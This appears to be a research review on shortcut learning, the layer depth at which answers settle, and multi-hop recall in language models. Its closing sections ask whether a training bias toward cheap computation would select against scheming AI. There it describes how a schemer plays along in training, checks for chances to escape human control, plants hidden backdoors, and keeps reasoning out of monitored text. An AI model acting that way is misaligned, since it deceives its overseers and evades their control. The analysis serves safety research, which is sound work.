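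When both routes contribute, the answer's prediction depth reflects their combined effect. The direct connection might make "Austin" the top prediction in a middle layer, and the Texas features in the two-step route might then keep it ahead of alternatives such as "Houston".

### Newer models

Recent models still often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. They correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step Wikidata questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps, although they could recall every individual fact.

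The models did much better when the facts were in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts. All three were at least 94% accurate on chains of up to three steps, even though they could not have learned associations between the invented names in training. At six steps, Kimi's accuracy was 29% and the other two were no better than chance. With real names in the prompt, accuracy at six steps was 36% to 71%. The models could then also use their memory, and some of the improvement may come from direct associations between the two ends of a chain.

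Larger models seem to have the same problem. In a separate test with artificial networks of linked items, the three models almost always named a neighbour of the starting item but named an item two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4, tested without written reasoning, were more accurate when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added as filler.

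| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let users switch off its reasoning, so the post used a workaround, which makes its figures for that model less certain. The improvement from filler is still informative about depth, because the filler numbers are the same for every question, so they can't pass on an intermediate answer as text, and they add no layers. They do give the model more positions at which to look up facts in parallel. Running out of layers therefore can't be the whole reason that these models fail on two-step questions, although the extra positions might also let a model complete the first lookup in an earlier layer.

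### Comparing a shortcut answer with a composed one

None of this work directly tests whether a model settles shortcut answers in earlier layers than answers it composes from two facts. Ju and colleagues identified likely shortcuts but didn't report when the answers formed. Biran and colleagues tracked the layers but had filtered out the likely shortcuts, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't compare the depths of the two routes they found.

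Goya and Gaudí are a suitable pair for such a test because the two prompts differ only in the name, and both have Spain as the bridge entity and "Madrid" as the answer. Suppose the tuned lens gives these top predictions, invented for illustration, at the last token in a 32-layer model.

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goya | the | Paris | Madrid | Madrid | Madrid | Madrid | Madrid |
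| Gaudí | the | Paris | Barcelona | Barcelona | Madrid | Madrid | Madrid |

Based only on the layers in the table, the prediction depth is 16 for Goya and 24 for Gaudí. These depths are consistent with the model using the direct route for Goya and the two-step route for Gaudí, but they don't show which routes it used. To find out, experimenters could borrow Lindsey and colleagues' test and replace the representation of Spain with one of France at the end of the phrase "the country where Francisco Goya was born". If the answer changes to "Paris", the model was using the bridge entity. If it stays "Madrid", the direct route is strong enough to produce the answer alone. The swap has to happen before the information moves to the last token, so experimenters would have to try it at several layers.

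If the answer changes to "Paris" for both names, the eight-layer gap would have another cause. For example, the two routes give the same answer for Goya but different answers for Gaudí, so a model could take longer to settle Gaudí's answer even though it used Spain in both cases. The gap would then reflect the delay from overcoming a misleading association, not from a second lookup. To tell these two delays apart, the experimenters could add a third Spaniard whose name rarely appears with any particular city.

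The gap could also come from the lens itself. In ordinary text, "Madrid" often follows "Goya", so a lens trained on such text might output "Madrid" from traces of the name at layer 16, even if the model isn't using them to answer. To check, the experimenters could copy the last token's activations at layer 16 of the Goya prompt into the same place in a prompt about Paul Cézanne, who was born in France. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Madrid", the later layers use the information the lens detected.

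Wrong answers would be harder to compare. A model that answers "Barcelona" for Gaudí has almost certainly used a shortcut, but correct two-step reasoning on the same question would not give "Barcelona". To get that answer from two-step reasoning, the experimenters would need a different question, such as one asking for the capital of the Spanish region where Salvador Dalí was born, and the change in wording might affect the prediction depth.

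One pair isn't enough evidence, because names differ in familiarity and token count. A proper test would use many pairs with the same bridge entity and the same answer. It would match the names on how often they appear in the training text and vary only how often they appear with the answer. It would also include only people whose country of birth the model can name, since without Gaudí's country of birth, for example, it can't take the two-step route.

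## Does early settling show that training favours cheap computation?

Early settling saves no computation in an ordinary network, which runs every layer on every picture. The usual training loss depends only on the network's answers and, in many cases, a small penalty for large weights, so it doesn't directly favour solutions that settle sooner. If training has a speed bias, it must arise indirectly, through something else that affects training.

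One reply is that short computations save capacity, even though they don't make the network run faster. A network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of channels in each. If recognising a beak takes eight layers, the channels it uses in those layers aren't available for other computations, whereas a water detector that finishes in two layers leaves channels in the later layers free. A network built from short computations could therefore fit more of the training data than one built from long computations.

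Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 relied on the background in Waterbirds even though it had enough capacity to fit every training picture. This is evidence against the idea that networks take shortcuts because shortcuts require less computation, since that effect should weaken when a network has capacity to spare.

### Features that are easy to extract

Hermann and colleagues explain shortcuts by availability, and in their main experiments the more available feature takes no less computation to read. Each input was a list of 100 numbers. To make it, they took one random direction for the shortcut and another for the core feature, multiplied each by its feature's value and an amplification factor, and added the results. A single weighted sum of these numbers can recover either feature at any amplification, so both need the same number of layers.

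Dense networks with eight hidden layers still preferred the more amplified feature, even when it predicted the label less well. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more the networks relied on this shortcut than the best possible classifier for the same data, which also uses it to some extent. Networks without nonlinear functions had little excess reliance, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. A network with one hidden layer has almost no difference between settling early and settling late, so a preference for shortcuts doesn't require a preference for fewer layers.

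The excess reliance also grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. Their shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature but predicted fewer of the labels (85% against 90%). If networks used shortcuts because they had too few layers, deeper networks should have relied on them less. Similarly, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues found that the deeper of two networks learns the shortcut.

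Their theory covers a very wide network with one hidden layer and a common nonlinear function, the ReLU. It approximates the network with a kernel, a function that measures how similar the network treats two inputs as being. Let a₁ and a₂ be the features' amplifications, and μ₁ and μ₂ the distance of each feature's class average from zero, which grows with predictivity. The network's sensitivity to the two features then differs by a positive multiple of

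a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

The feature with the larger product of amplification (a) and μ wins. A feature that predicts 90% of labels has a μ of about 1.28, and one that predicts 85% has a μ of about 1.04, so the weaker feature wins once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. In a linear network, the difference is always zero.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size. Hermann and colleagues measure sensitivity by taking successive derivatives, and the two features' sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative. They also assume that the data vary little within each class, and replace the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

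Another experiment by Hermann and colleagues comes closer to testing whether networks favour features that take less computation. They gave the two features equal amplification but passed the core feature through extra layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so that a classifier would have to undo those layers to recover it. The trained networks relied more on the feature that needed less undoing. A speed bias would produce this result, but a deeply buried feature is probably also slower to learn, which could also explain it. Hermann and colleagues didn't measure when the networks learned each feature or at which layer the answers settled.

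On Waterbirds pictures, a ResNet-18 relied less on the background when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, turned it grey or covered it with noise. Removing patches is the most informative of these changes, because a smaller stretch of water probably takes about as many layers to recognise as a larger one but contributes less to the input. The result therefore fits amplification better than a preference for features that take fewer layers to compute.

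### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) also uses a kernel, but focuses on how common the shortcut is. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one picture changes the network's output for another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the pictures, and each has an eigenvalue, λ, that determines how fast the network learns that pattern. In a very wide network, the error along a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time.

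Lim and colleagues work out the eigenvalues for a linear network whose training data form clusters. Cluster k holds a share π_k of the data and has a variance of σ_k². The eigenvalue of pattern i is

λ_i = Σ π_k σ_k² + a_i,

where a_i is larger when big clusters have their centres along the pattern's direction, and larger still when those centres are far from the origin. Amplifying a shortcut therefore raises its eigenvalue too, but Lim and colleagues restrict their analysis to centres at similar distances, so that the differences come from the sizes of the clusters.

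Suppose 95% of the pictures form a cluster along the shortcut's direction, and the other 5%, the conflicting examples, form one at right angles to it. Both centres are at distance 1 from the origin, and each cluster has variance 0.1. Then a_i is each cluster's share of the pictures, so the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15. When 5% of the error along the shortcut's direction remains, about 65% of the error along the other direction remains.

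Longer training doesn't remove the imbalance. In the finished network, Lim and colleagues' formula gives the shortcut's direction a weight of about 0.90 and the other direction 0.33. The difference comes from the variance within the clusters. If that variance were zero, the two weights would be equal, no matter how unequal the clusters were.

None of this involves the depth at which the network computes anything, because without nonlinear functions any number of layers amounts to a single weighted sum. Adding layers only multiplies the kernel by a constant. So a shortcut can be learned first and stay dominant even in a model that has no distinction between shallow and deep computation.

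The evidence from a more realistic network is weaker. Lim and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and measured how closely different labellings of 500 training pictures matched the top patterns of its kernel. The shortcut labelling matched better than the true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But they had chosen the shortcut labelling by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, so they already knew the network tended to learn it. The kernel also adds up contributions from the weights in all layers, so a close match doesn't show that the early layers produced it. Some shortcuts, such as gender on CelebA, seem to need the later blocks.

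*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the kernel approximation. It analyses nonlinear networks trained with minibatch SGD, the usual method of updating the weights from small random batches of data. It also concerns which feature training prioritizes, so it doesn't establish a preference for short computations.

### The price that training does charge

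Many training recipes penalise the size of the weights. In a ResNet, this acts roughly like a penalty on the number of layers used, because a block with all its weights at zero passes its input on unchanged, and every block that does something adds to the penalty. In a network without skip connections, a layer needs non-zero weights even to pass its activations on, so leaving it idle reduces the penalty much less.

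*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* tested seven strengths of this penalty on CIFAR-10 with a planted shortcut that was right 95% of the time. With a weak penalty, the weights kept growing and the network kept relying on the shortcut. With a moderate penalty, the weights grew and then shrank, and accuracy on clean pictures reached its best value of about 58%. With a strong penalty, the weights stayed small from the first epoch and the network learned poorly.

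Shortcut reliance therefore changes with the penalty on weights, but in the opposite direction from what a simple speed bias would predict. If smaller weights go with giving up the shortcut, then the shortcut is the solution that needs larger weights. When the shortcut predicted the label perfectly, the moderate penalty didn't help, and accuracy on clean pictures was 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

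Early settling doesn't depend on the penalty either. Baldock and colleagues considered using one when they tuned their networks, but the final networks all had it set to zero and still settled their answers for easy pictures within a few layers.

### Extra layers that add little

The strongest evidence for something like a preference for shallow solutions comes from Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul's *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). At each layer, they assign each training picture to the class whose average activations are closest to the picture's. The effective depth is the first layer at which this method misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the training pictures. With ε = 0.02, that allows 1,000 errors on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

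Effective depth is a single number for a whole training set and uses the correct labels, whereas prediction depth is measured for each picture and uses the network's own answer. A network can therefore have a low effective depth while some pictures have a high prediction depth.

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, with 400 channels in each layer. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, every layer from the eighth onward separated the training classes almost perfectly. They found the same result on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with five random starts each. For a given ε, the effective depth hardly changed as they added layers. They call this the minimal depth hypothesis.

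Networks with twice as many layers finished sorting at about the same layer as the shallower ones, which is also evidence against the idea that a shortage of layers causes early settling. If it did, the deeper networks would be expected to settle later. One natural conclusion is that SGD is biased towards shallow solutions.

However, as Galanti and colleagues point out, the depth that training reaches may not be the smallest possible. If some setting of the weights could separate the classes in four layers, a network that takes seven isn't minimising depth. Training shorter networks can show that a certain depth is enough, but a failed run doesn't prove that no weights would work. Another explanation for the constant depth is that each layer separates the classes as far as it can, because this lowers the loss, and the separation is complete once enough layers have contributed. That would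 produce early settling without any preference among solutions that fit equally well.

They also report that effective depth increases when some training labels are random. With ten-layer networks on CIFAR-10, it rose from 5 to 6 when 10% of the labels were random. On MNIST, it rose from 5 to 10 with only 2% random labels and ε = 0.01. The threshold may explain most of the jump on MNIST. About 1.8% of the labels would be wrong, since a random label is sometimes right by chance. A layer that classified every digit correctly would therefore exceed the 1% error limit, and only a layer that had memorised some of the wrong labels could meet it. The other 98% of the digits might settle at the same layers as before.

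Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) questions whether it is optimal for classes to collapse into tight clusters across many layers, and contrasts this with a bias towards low-rank solutions, which use few independent directions. If that bias shapes the deep layers, the depth at which the classes separate could be a side effect of it. Language models also seem to behave differently. Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen models, and their results suggest that the deeper one spreads similar work over more layers.

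None of Galanti and colleagues' datasets had a planted shortcut. Their result is about how early in its layers a network sorts its training pictures, and doesn't show which of two cues it would use.

### When the classes separate only at the end

Early settling may depend on how hard training pushes for confident answers. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the right class's score pulls further ahead of the others, so training continues to widen the gap after the answer is correct. Baldock and colleagues tried removing this incentive with a zero-margin hinge loss,

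ℓ(x) = Σ_{j≠i} max(0, z_j − z_i),

where z_i is the score of the correct class i and z_j the score of another class. (They print the two scores in the opposite order, which must be a slip, since that version would penalise correct answers.) The loss is zero as soon as the correct class has the highest score, by however little.

They trained VGG16s to tell horses from deer, using 4,096 CIFAR-10 pictures. Because other studies had linked the usual small batches and large steps to wide margins, they also replaced these with gradient descent on all the pictures at once, in very small steps. The table shows all four combinations of loss and training method.

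| Loss | Training method | Accuracy | Average output margin | Classes separate only in the last layers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small batches, large steps | 87.6% | 16 | No |
| Cross-entropy | All pictures, small steps | 86.7% | 11 | No |
| Zero-margin hinge | Small batches, large steps | 83.9% | 0.06 | No |
| Zero-margin hinge | All pictures, small steps | 69.5% | 0.0002 | Yes |

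When both changed, the output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the training pictures formed clusters by class only in the last layers. None of the four networks' losses penalised depth. A change in training can therefore move the settling point from the early or middle layers to the end without changing how much computation each layer takes, which is hard to explain if early settling reflects a general preference for less computation.

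The margin can't be the whole explanation. Changing only the loss cut the margin by a factor of more than 250, but the pictures still clustered before the last layers. Late clustering appeared only when the loss, batch size and learning rate all changed together.

The batch size and the learning rate also changed together in every comparison. With the hinge loss, the batch grew from 256 pictures to 4,096, while the initial learning rate fell by a factor of 625 and the number of steps rose from 7,500 to 800,000. So the experiment can't separate the effects of batch size and learning rate. Li and colleagues found that batch size can itself change which feature a network favours. Two more runs would help separate the effects, one on all the pictures with a large learning rate and one on small batches with a small learning rate.

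The last network was also much worse at the task, with 69.5% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. Its probes on new pictures were only slightly more accurate than those of an untrained network. Its early layers may have hardly changed from their random starting weights, because each picture stopped contributing to the updates once the network got it right, and its last layers may have memorised the training pictures. If so, the experiment would show what happens when early layers learn little, not what happens when a network could learn either a short computation or a long one. Baldock and colleagues say that many unknown factors could contribute and that they are simply reporting the intervention and its outcome.

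Lim and colleagues' results suggest that early settling and shortcut learning can also have different causes. They proved that a strong penalty on the size of a linear network's output makes its decisions approach those it would make with a squared-error loss, and those decisions still favour the shortcut. Small margins may therefore delay settling without making a network less reliant on a shortcut.

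### What would count as a speed bias

Evidence of a speed bias would have to show that networks rely on a feature because it needs less computation. At a minimum, answers based on the shortcut would have to settle in earlier layers than answers based on a core feature that predicts the label equally well and that the network learns equally early. Without this matching, a difference in depth could reflect availability or learning speed. No study appears to have matched both predictiveness and learning time. Murali and colleagues' white patches predicted the label about as well as the KMNIST characters and lowered the average depth, but they were probably much quicker to learn. Hermann and colleagues came closest to varying computation alone, with their buried features, but did not measure settling depth.

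Second, the network would have to use the shortcut at the layer where the probes find it. Researchers have tested parts of this separately: the hybrid experiments located the blocks where a network encodes a shortcut, and Lindsey and colleagues showed that changing a language model's internal features changed its answer. Neither group checked whether answers that depended on a shortcut settled earlier than comparable answers that didn't.

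Third, reliance on the shortcut should change when computation is penalised. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) ran an experiment of this kind in *OccamNets*. An ordinary network applies the same depth to every example, but they built a ResNet-18 that can answer early. It has four exits, the first of which is used only in training. It also limits how much of the image each exit can use, by pushing locations with little evidence for the correct class towards equal scores for all classes.

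One of their tests, Biased MNIST, places a digit in one cell of a 5 by 5 grid. In training, six cues, including the digit's size and colour, the background texture and letters in nearby cells, each agree with the digit 95% of the time. In the test pictures, the cues don't predict the digit. COCO-on-Places uses the same setup with objects pasted onto scenes. The table shows accuracy when the shortcuts no longer help, for the full network and for versions with one part removed.

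| Network | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| OccamNet | 65.0% | 43.4% |
| Without the early exits | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| Without the limit on locations | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Without the weights that direct later exits to harder examples | 66.3% | 40.8% |

On Biased MNIST, removing the early exits cancelled the entire gain, but exits without the limit on locations gave only about 11 of the 28 extra points. On a third dataset, BAR, the gain from 51.3% to 52.6% was smaller than the variation between runs.

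Rewarding early answers reduced shortcut reliance in this experiment. If shortcuts always took the least computation, rewarding early answers should have increased that reliance. The pattern across the cues is harder to interpret. Shrestha and colleagues compared accuracy on pictures where a cue agreed with the digit and pictures where it didn't. In the ordinary network, the gap was about 46 points for the digit's colour, 44 for the background texture and 11 for the letters. In the OccamNet, it was 35, 19 and roughly zero. Colour takes the least computation of these cues and kept the most influence, as we would expect from a speed bias. But the letters and the background lie outside the digit, so the limit on locations could have removed them while leaving the digit's colour in place.

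The pressure to compute less was also indirect. During training, every picture went through all the layers, and the loss at each exit rewarded correct answers at that depth. The gates that decide when to stop were trained on whether each exit's answer was correct, but Shrestha and colleagues kept the gates' training signal from reaching the layers below. Their network was also narrower than the ordinary ResNet-18. They don't report which exits the network used for the conflicting pictures, so it isn't known whether early answers relied on shortcuts more than late ones.

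A more direct test would give the early exits a weight in the loss, increase it from zero, and measure shortcut reliance at each value while holding everything else constant. If ordinary training already has a strong speed bias, a small weight should change little. Studies without shortcuts suggest that it changes a lot. When Kaya and colleagues trained VGG-16 jointly with its exits, its accuracy at half the computation was 12 points higher than when they added exits to an already trained network. Ordinary training had therefore fallen well short of the early accuracy the network could reach.

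Layer dropping would penalise depth in a different way. It skips randomly chosen layers at each training step, so a feature that needs many layers will often fail to form, while one that needs only a few will usually survive. Measuring shortcut reliance at several dropping rates, with one shortcut that needs few layers and another that needs many, would show whether the network moves towards whichever cue needs fewer layers. If the experiment used only the shortcut that needs few layers, a rise in reliance could also mean that dropping layers had made the core feature too hard to learn.

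## Does this evidence bear on the claim that scheming is computationally costly?

An AI that schemes has to do more reasoning than one that simply does its task, so a speed bias in training might select against scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. It defines a schemer as a model that understands its training process and performs well in it to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

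Suppose a developer trains a model to fix bugs in programs, and training could produce either of two models. One finds the bug and corrects it because it aims to fix bugs. The other, a schemer with an unrelated aim, makes the same correction, but only after reasoning that the developer would retrain it if it did badly, and that keeping its aim intact now would let it pursue that aim later. Since the corrections are the same, training can't favour either model on the basis of its answers, but it could still favour the one that needs less computation.

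Evan Hubinger makes a similar comparison in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk. He thinks a deceptive model needs at least a couple of extra steps of reasoning, and that speed is the only respect in which such models do worse than honest ones. The forum post *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* conjectures that if a task doesn't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance isn't deceptive. It compares an employee who thinks only about the job with one who also thinks about how the job could help him replace his boss, but adds that it is unclear how well such ideas apply to neural networks. Another post, *Deception I ain't got time for that*, suggests modifying training to favour programs that use less computation.

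### How much extra reasoning?

Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer has to decide to do well in training to serve its later aim. It also has to check whether it could escape human control now, without falling for a test disguised as an opportunity. Some schemers would also do harm before escaping, for example by putting backdoors in the code they write, and would have to hide it.

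He expects the decision to be fairly easy for a capable model and the checking to be harder, at least if people monitor the model closely. He compares it to planning a crime in a state where the police control much of what you see and keep trying to trick you into committing one. Doing harm early would burden the model most, because it would have to keep a false story consistent, and deliberately poor work directly lowers its reward.

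To estimate how much computation the decision alone takes, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence. If the decision takes ten steps and the network doesn't start on the task until it has finished them, the decision uses 0.1% of the available steps. But schemers have an advantage in simplicity. Many different long-term aims would lead a model to do well in training, so training can select one that takes few weights to specify. Carlsmith estimates that this frees at most 0.0001% of the weights, a thousandth of the share of steps that the decision uses.

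These percentages measure different things, so the comparison depends on how much each one matters in training. The 0.1% is also a share of sequential steps, not of arithmetic. If the ten steps used only 1% of each layer's channels, they would take about 0.001% of the arithmetic, and the other channels could work on the task at the same time. But real networks have fewer layers. Carlsmith mentions reports that GPT-4 has about 120. With ten steps per layer, the same decision would use about 0.8% of the steps. He calls his calculation initial and hazy, and notes that parallel processing or memory could change the result.

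Hubinger thinks the simplicity advantage is larger. In his view, a model that aims directly at the training goal has to specify that goal in its weights, and a more complicated goal takes more weights. A deceptive model needs only a simple goal, because it can work out the training goal as it runs. Carlsmith answers that any sufficiently capable model will already represent the training goal as part of its knowledge of the world, so it only needs a pointer to that goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, the pointer would take 50 weights in a model that may have a trillion.

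### From shortcuts to scheming

Evidence about shortcuts in classifiers supports the speed argument only if four claims hold:

1. Networks settle shortcut-based answers in earlier layers than other answers.
2. They do so because training favours cheap computation.
3. The same preference acts on extra reasoning in large models.
4. The preference is strong enough to affect which model training produces.

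The evidence partly supports the claim that shortcut-based answers are settled in early layers. White patches lowered the average prediction depth in Murali and colleagues' comparison of separate networks, but other shortcuts, such as gender on CelebA and the backdoor in Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16, seem to act mainly in later layers.

We still don't know why shortcut-based answers settle in early layers. How available a feature is and how quickly the network learns it can explain much of the evidence, without any preference for less computation.

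The step from classifiers to large models has the least support. A network trained on Waterbirds can use the background in place of the bird, so the two cues compete. A schemer still has to find the bug, so its scheming adds to the work of the task instead of replacing it. The equivalent would be a classifier that recognises the bird and also does some unrelated computation. Shortcut studies don't measure whether training removes such extra work. The backdoored VGG-16 comes closest, since it still classified ordinary pictures well while following an extra rule, but the attacker had deliberately trained that rule into it.

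Language models offer a closer comparison. In Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku relied more on the two-step route than on the shortcut, so training had kept a longer computation even though a shorter one was available. But the longer route also works for cities the model doesn't directly associate with their state capital, so it probably helped the model in training. A schemer's reasoning might give it no comparable advantage over an honest model.

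Carlsmith doubts that the preference would be strong enough. A saving of 0.1% matters only if training pushes the model hard towards the best possible performance. Otherwise, he says, it could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as how early the developer stops training or how much space the model has for written reasoning. He is more optimistic about training that leaves a model little room to fall even slightly short of the best performance.

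One version of the speed argument doesn't depend on shortcuts. Carlsmith notes that extra reasoning might lower a model's reward by taking resources away from the task, in which case training would select against scheming even with no built-in preference for speed. This version depends on whether large models have spare capacity, and the evidence on that is mixed. The later layers of the models that Csordás and colleagues studied seem to do little more than refine the prediction of the next token, which might leave room for other work. But Wei and colleagues could skip very few layers in most newer models without losing much accuracy. Neither study tested whether extra reasoning makes a model worse at its task.

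### Stored conclusions and rare checks

Carlsmith points out that a schemer could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of repeating all the reasoning behind it every time. Storing the conclusion would take up weights, though, which would reduce the simplicity advantage. If that advantage is only about 50 weights, even a small stored conclusion could cancel it. Training might also keep the conclusion and discard the aim behind it, which would leave a model that just tries to do well in training.

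The 2022 forum post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* works through this trade-off by comparing three imagined programs.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out each time | Compared with the honest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | An aim close to the training goal | How to achieve that aim | – |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible aim | Why to play along, what training wants, and how to achieve it | Simpler but slower |
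| Fast deceptive | Both aims and a test for being in training | Which aim applies, and how to achieve it | Slightly more complex and slightly slower |

The fast deceptive program does slightly worse on both counts. The simple one does better only if training penalizes a program less for working out a fact repeatedly than for storing it in the weights. The post argues that storing is usually penalized less, because working something out by search means also considering several wrong candidates, but it describes this as a vague intuition.

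It also concedes that the extra computation per episode nearly disappears if a model has a memory that lasts from one training episode to the next, because the model could reason about its situation once and reuse its conclusions in all later episodes. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks might have such a memory.

The result of checking for a chance to escape is harder to store, because the situation changes. A patient schemer could use less computation by behaving exactly like a reward-seeking model until an obvious opportunity came along. Carlsmith thinks waiting has a disadvantage for the schemer, since people would have more time to improve their safeguards, possibly with the schemer's help. If the schemer checked more often, it would have less capacity for its task and might lose reward.

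### Cheap rules can be the wrong rules

Even a strong preference for less computation wouldn't necessarily make an AI safer, because it could favor shortcuts, which are also unintended rules. For example, a language model might agree with its user instead of checking the facts. In the post with the three programs, even the honest program may pursue an aim that only resembles the intended one and fails in new conditions, as relying on the background does on Waterbirds.

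Hubinger uses a shortcut to illustrate the opposite conclusion. He describes a network trained on red shapes of one kind and blue shapes of another, which always classifies by colour when the colours are swapped. He guesses that training will lead to deceptive models by default, just as it leads to colour here. In his analogy, deception is the solution that training finds easiest, while in the speed argument it is the one that needs more processing. Experiments with colours and shapes can't show which description fits scheming.

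A speed bias could still be worth having if it replaced schemers with models that rely on shortcuts. Testing a model on a conflicting example, such as a mallard in a bamboo forest, exposes a shortcut, whereas a schemer that recognised the test would behave well. Carlsmith considers schemers the most worrying kind of misaligned model partly for this reason. Pressure towards early answers can also reduce reliance on shortcuts, as it did when Shrestha and colleagues rewarded early answers.

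Hubinger's main objection is that favouring speed makes models worse. He cites a translation experiment in which researchers increased the size of the models' internal representations. Test performance was worst at about the size where a model could just fit its training data, and it improved again as models grew beyond that. The smallest model that fits the training data would therefore be a bad choice.

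This is weaker evidence about scheming than about size. Wider representations add arithmetic to each layer but no extra layers, while a schemer's chain of reasoning needs sequential steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that limiting those steps would do the same harm. Carlsmith also reports the researcher Rohin Shah's point that current models don't fit their training data, so they may not be near the worst size.

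### Layers and written reasoning

The evidence on prediction depth concerns layers within a single forward pass, which takes the same amount of computation for every input. Hubinger accordingly describes speed in machine learning as traditionally more of a hard cap than a gradual preference. Developers set the cap when they choose the network's size. The post with the three programs suggests starting with a small number of network runs per action and adding more only until the model performs well, so that a slow deceptive program never has time to finish.

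Written reasoning is different because each extra token needs another forward pass. Developers can charge for it directly, and some do. For example, they might give the model a reward of

score − λ × (number of tokens written),

where λ is the price of a token. If a correct answer scores 1 and λ is 0.0001, a schemer that writes 200 tokens about its own situation loses 0.02 every time, even when its answer is right. A charge like this is a speed bias by design, so nobody needs to infer it from shortcuts.

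Hubinger suggests that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, could favour the shortest route to an answer on each input. He expects this to discourage deception on easy inputs, where deception would add unnecessary work. On inputs that need long reasoning, deception might still be the easiest way to do well, so a model could be deceptive only on some inputs.

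A penalty on tokens also doesn't count the computation inside the model's layers. Carlsmith proposes putting models under time pressure and making them plan in text that people can read. If developers measure time in tokens, these proposals may conflict, because the model could use fewer tokens by leaving some of its reasoning out of the text. Hubinger warns that each forward pass could still be deceptive, whatever the written reasoning contains.

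A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one forward pass, which is probably why the models in *ImplicitHop* failed on most questions with four or more steps. A long deliberation about whether a situation is a test might therefore fail if the model can't write out its steps. But a schemer that had stored its conclusion, or had practised the same few steps throughout training, would need much less computation than a model answering an unfamiliar question.

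*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) provides evidence on a related idea, that unintended answers come from thinking too little. It tested seven models from four families on short scenarios, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a cognitive bias. It compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, set different limits on written reasoning, and counted the tokens the models actually used. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its counterpart, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned more.

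Like a shortcut, a bias of this kind is an unintended rule, and extra computation didn't correct it. So it is risky to assume that a little computation produces shortcuts and more computation removes them. The study doesn't test scheming, since these biases require no hidden aim. It also varied how much the models reasoned when answering, not how heavily training penalized reasoning.
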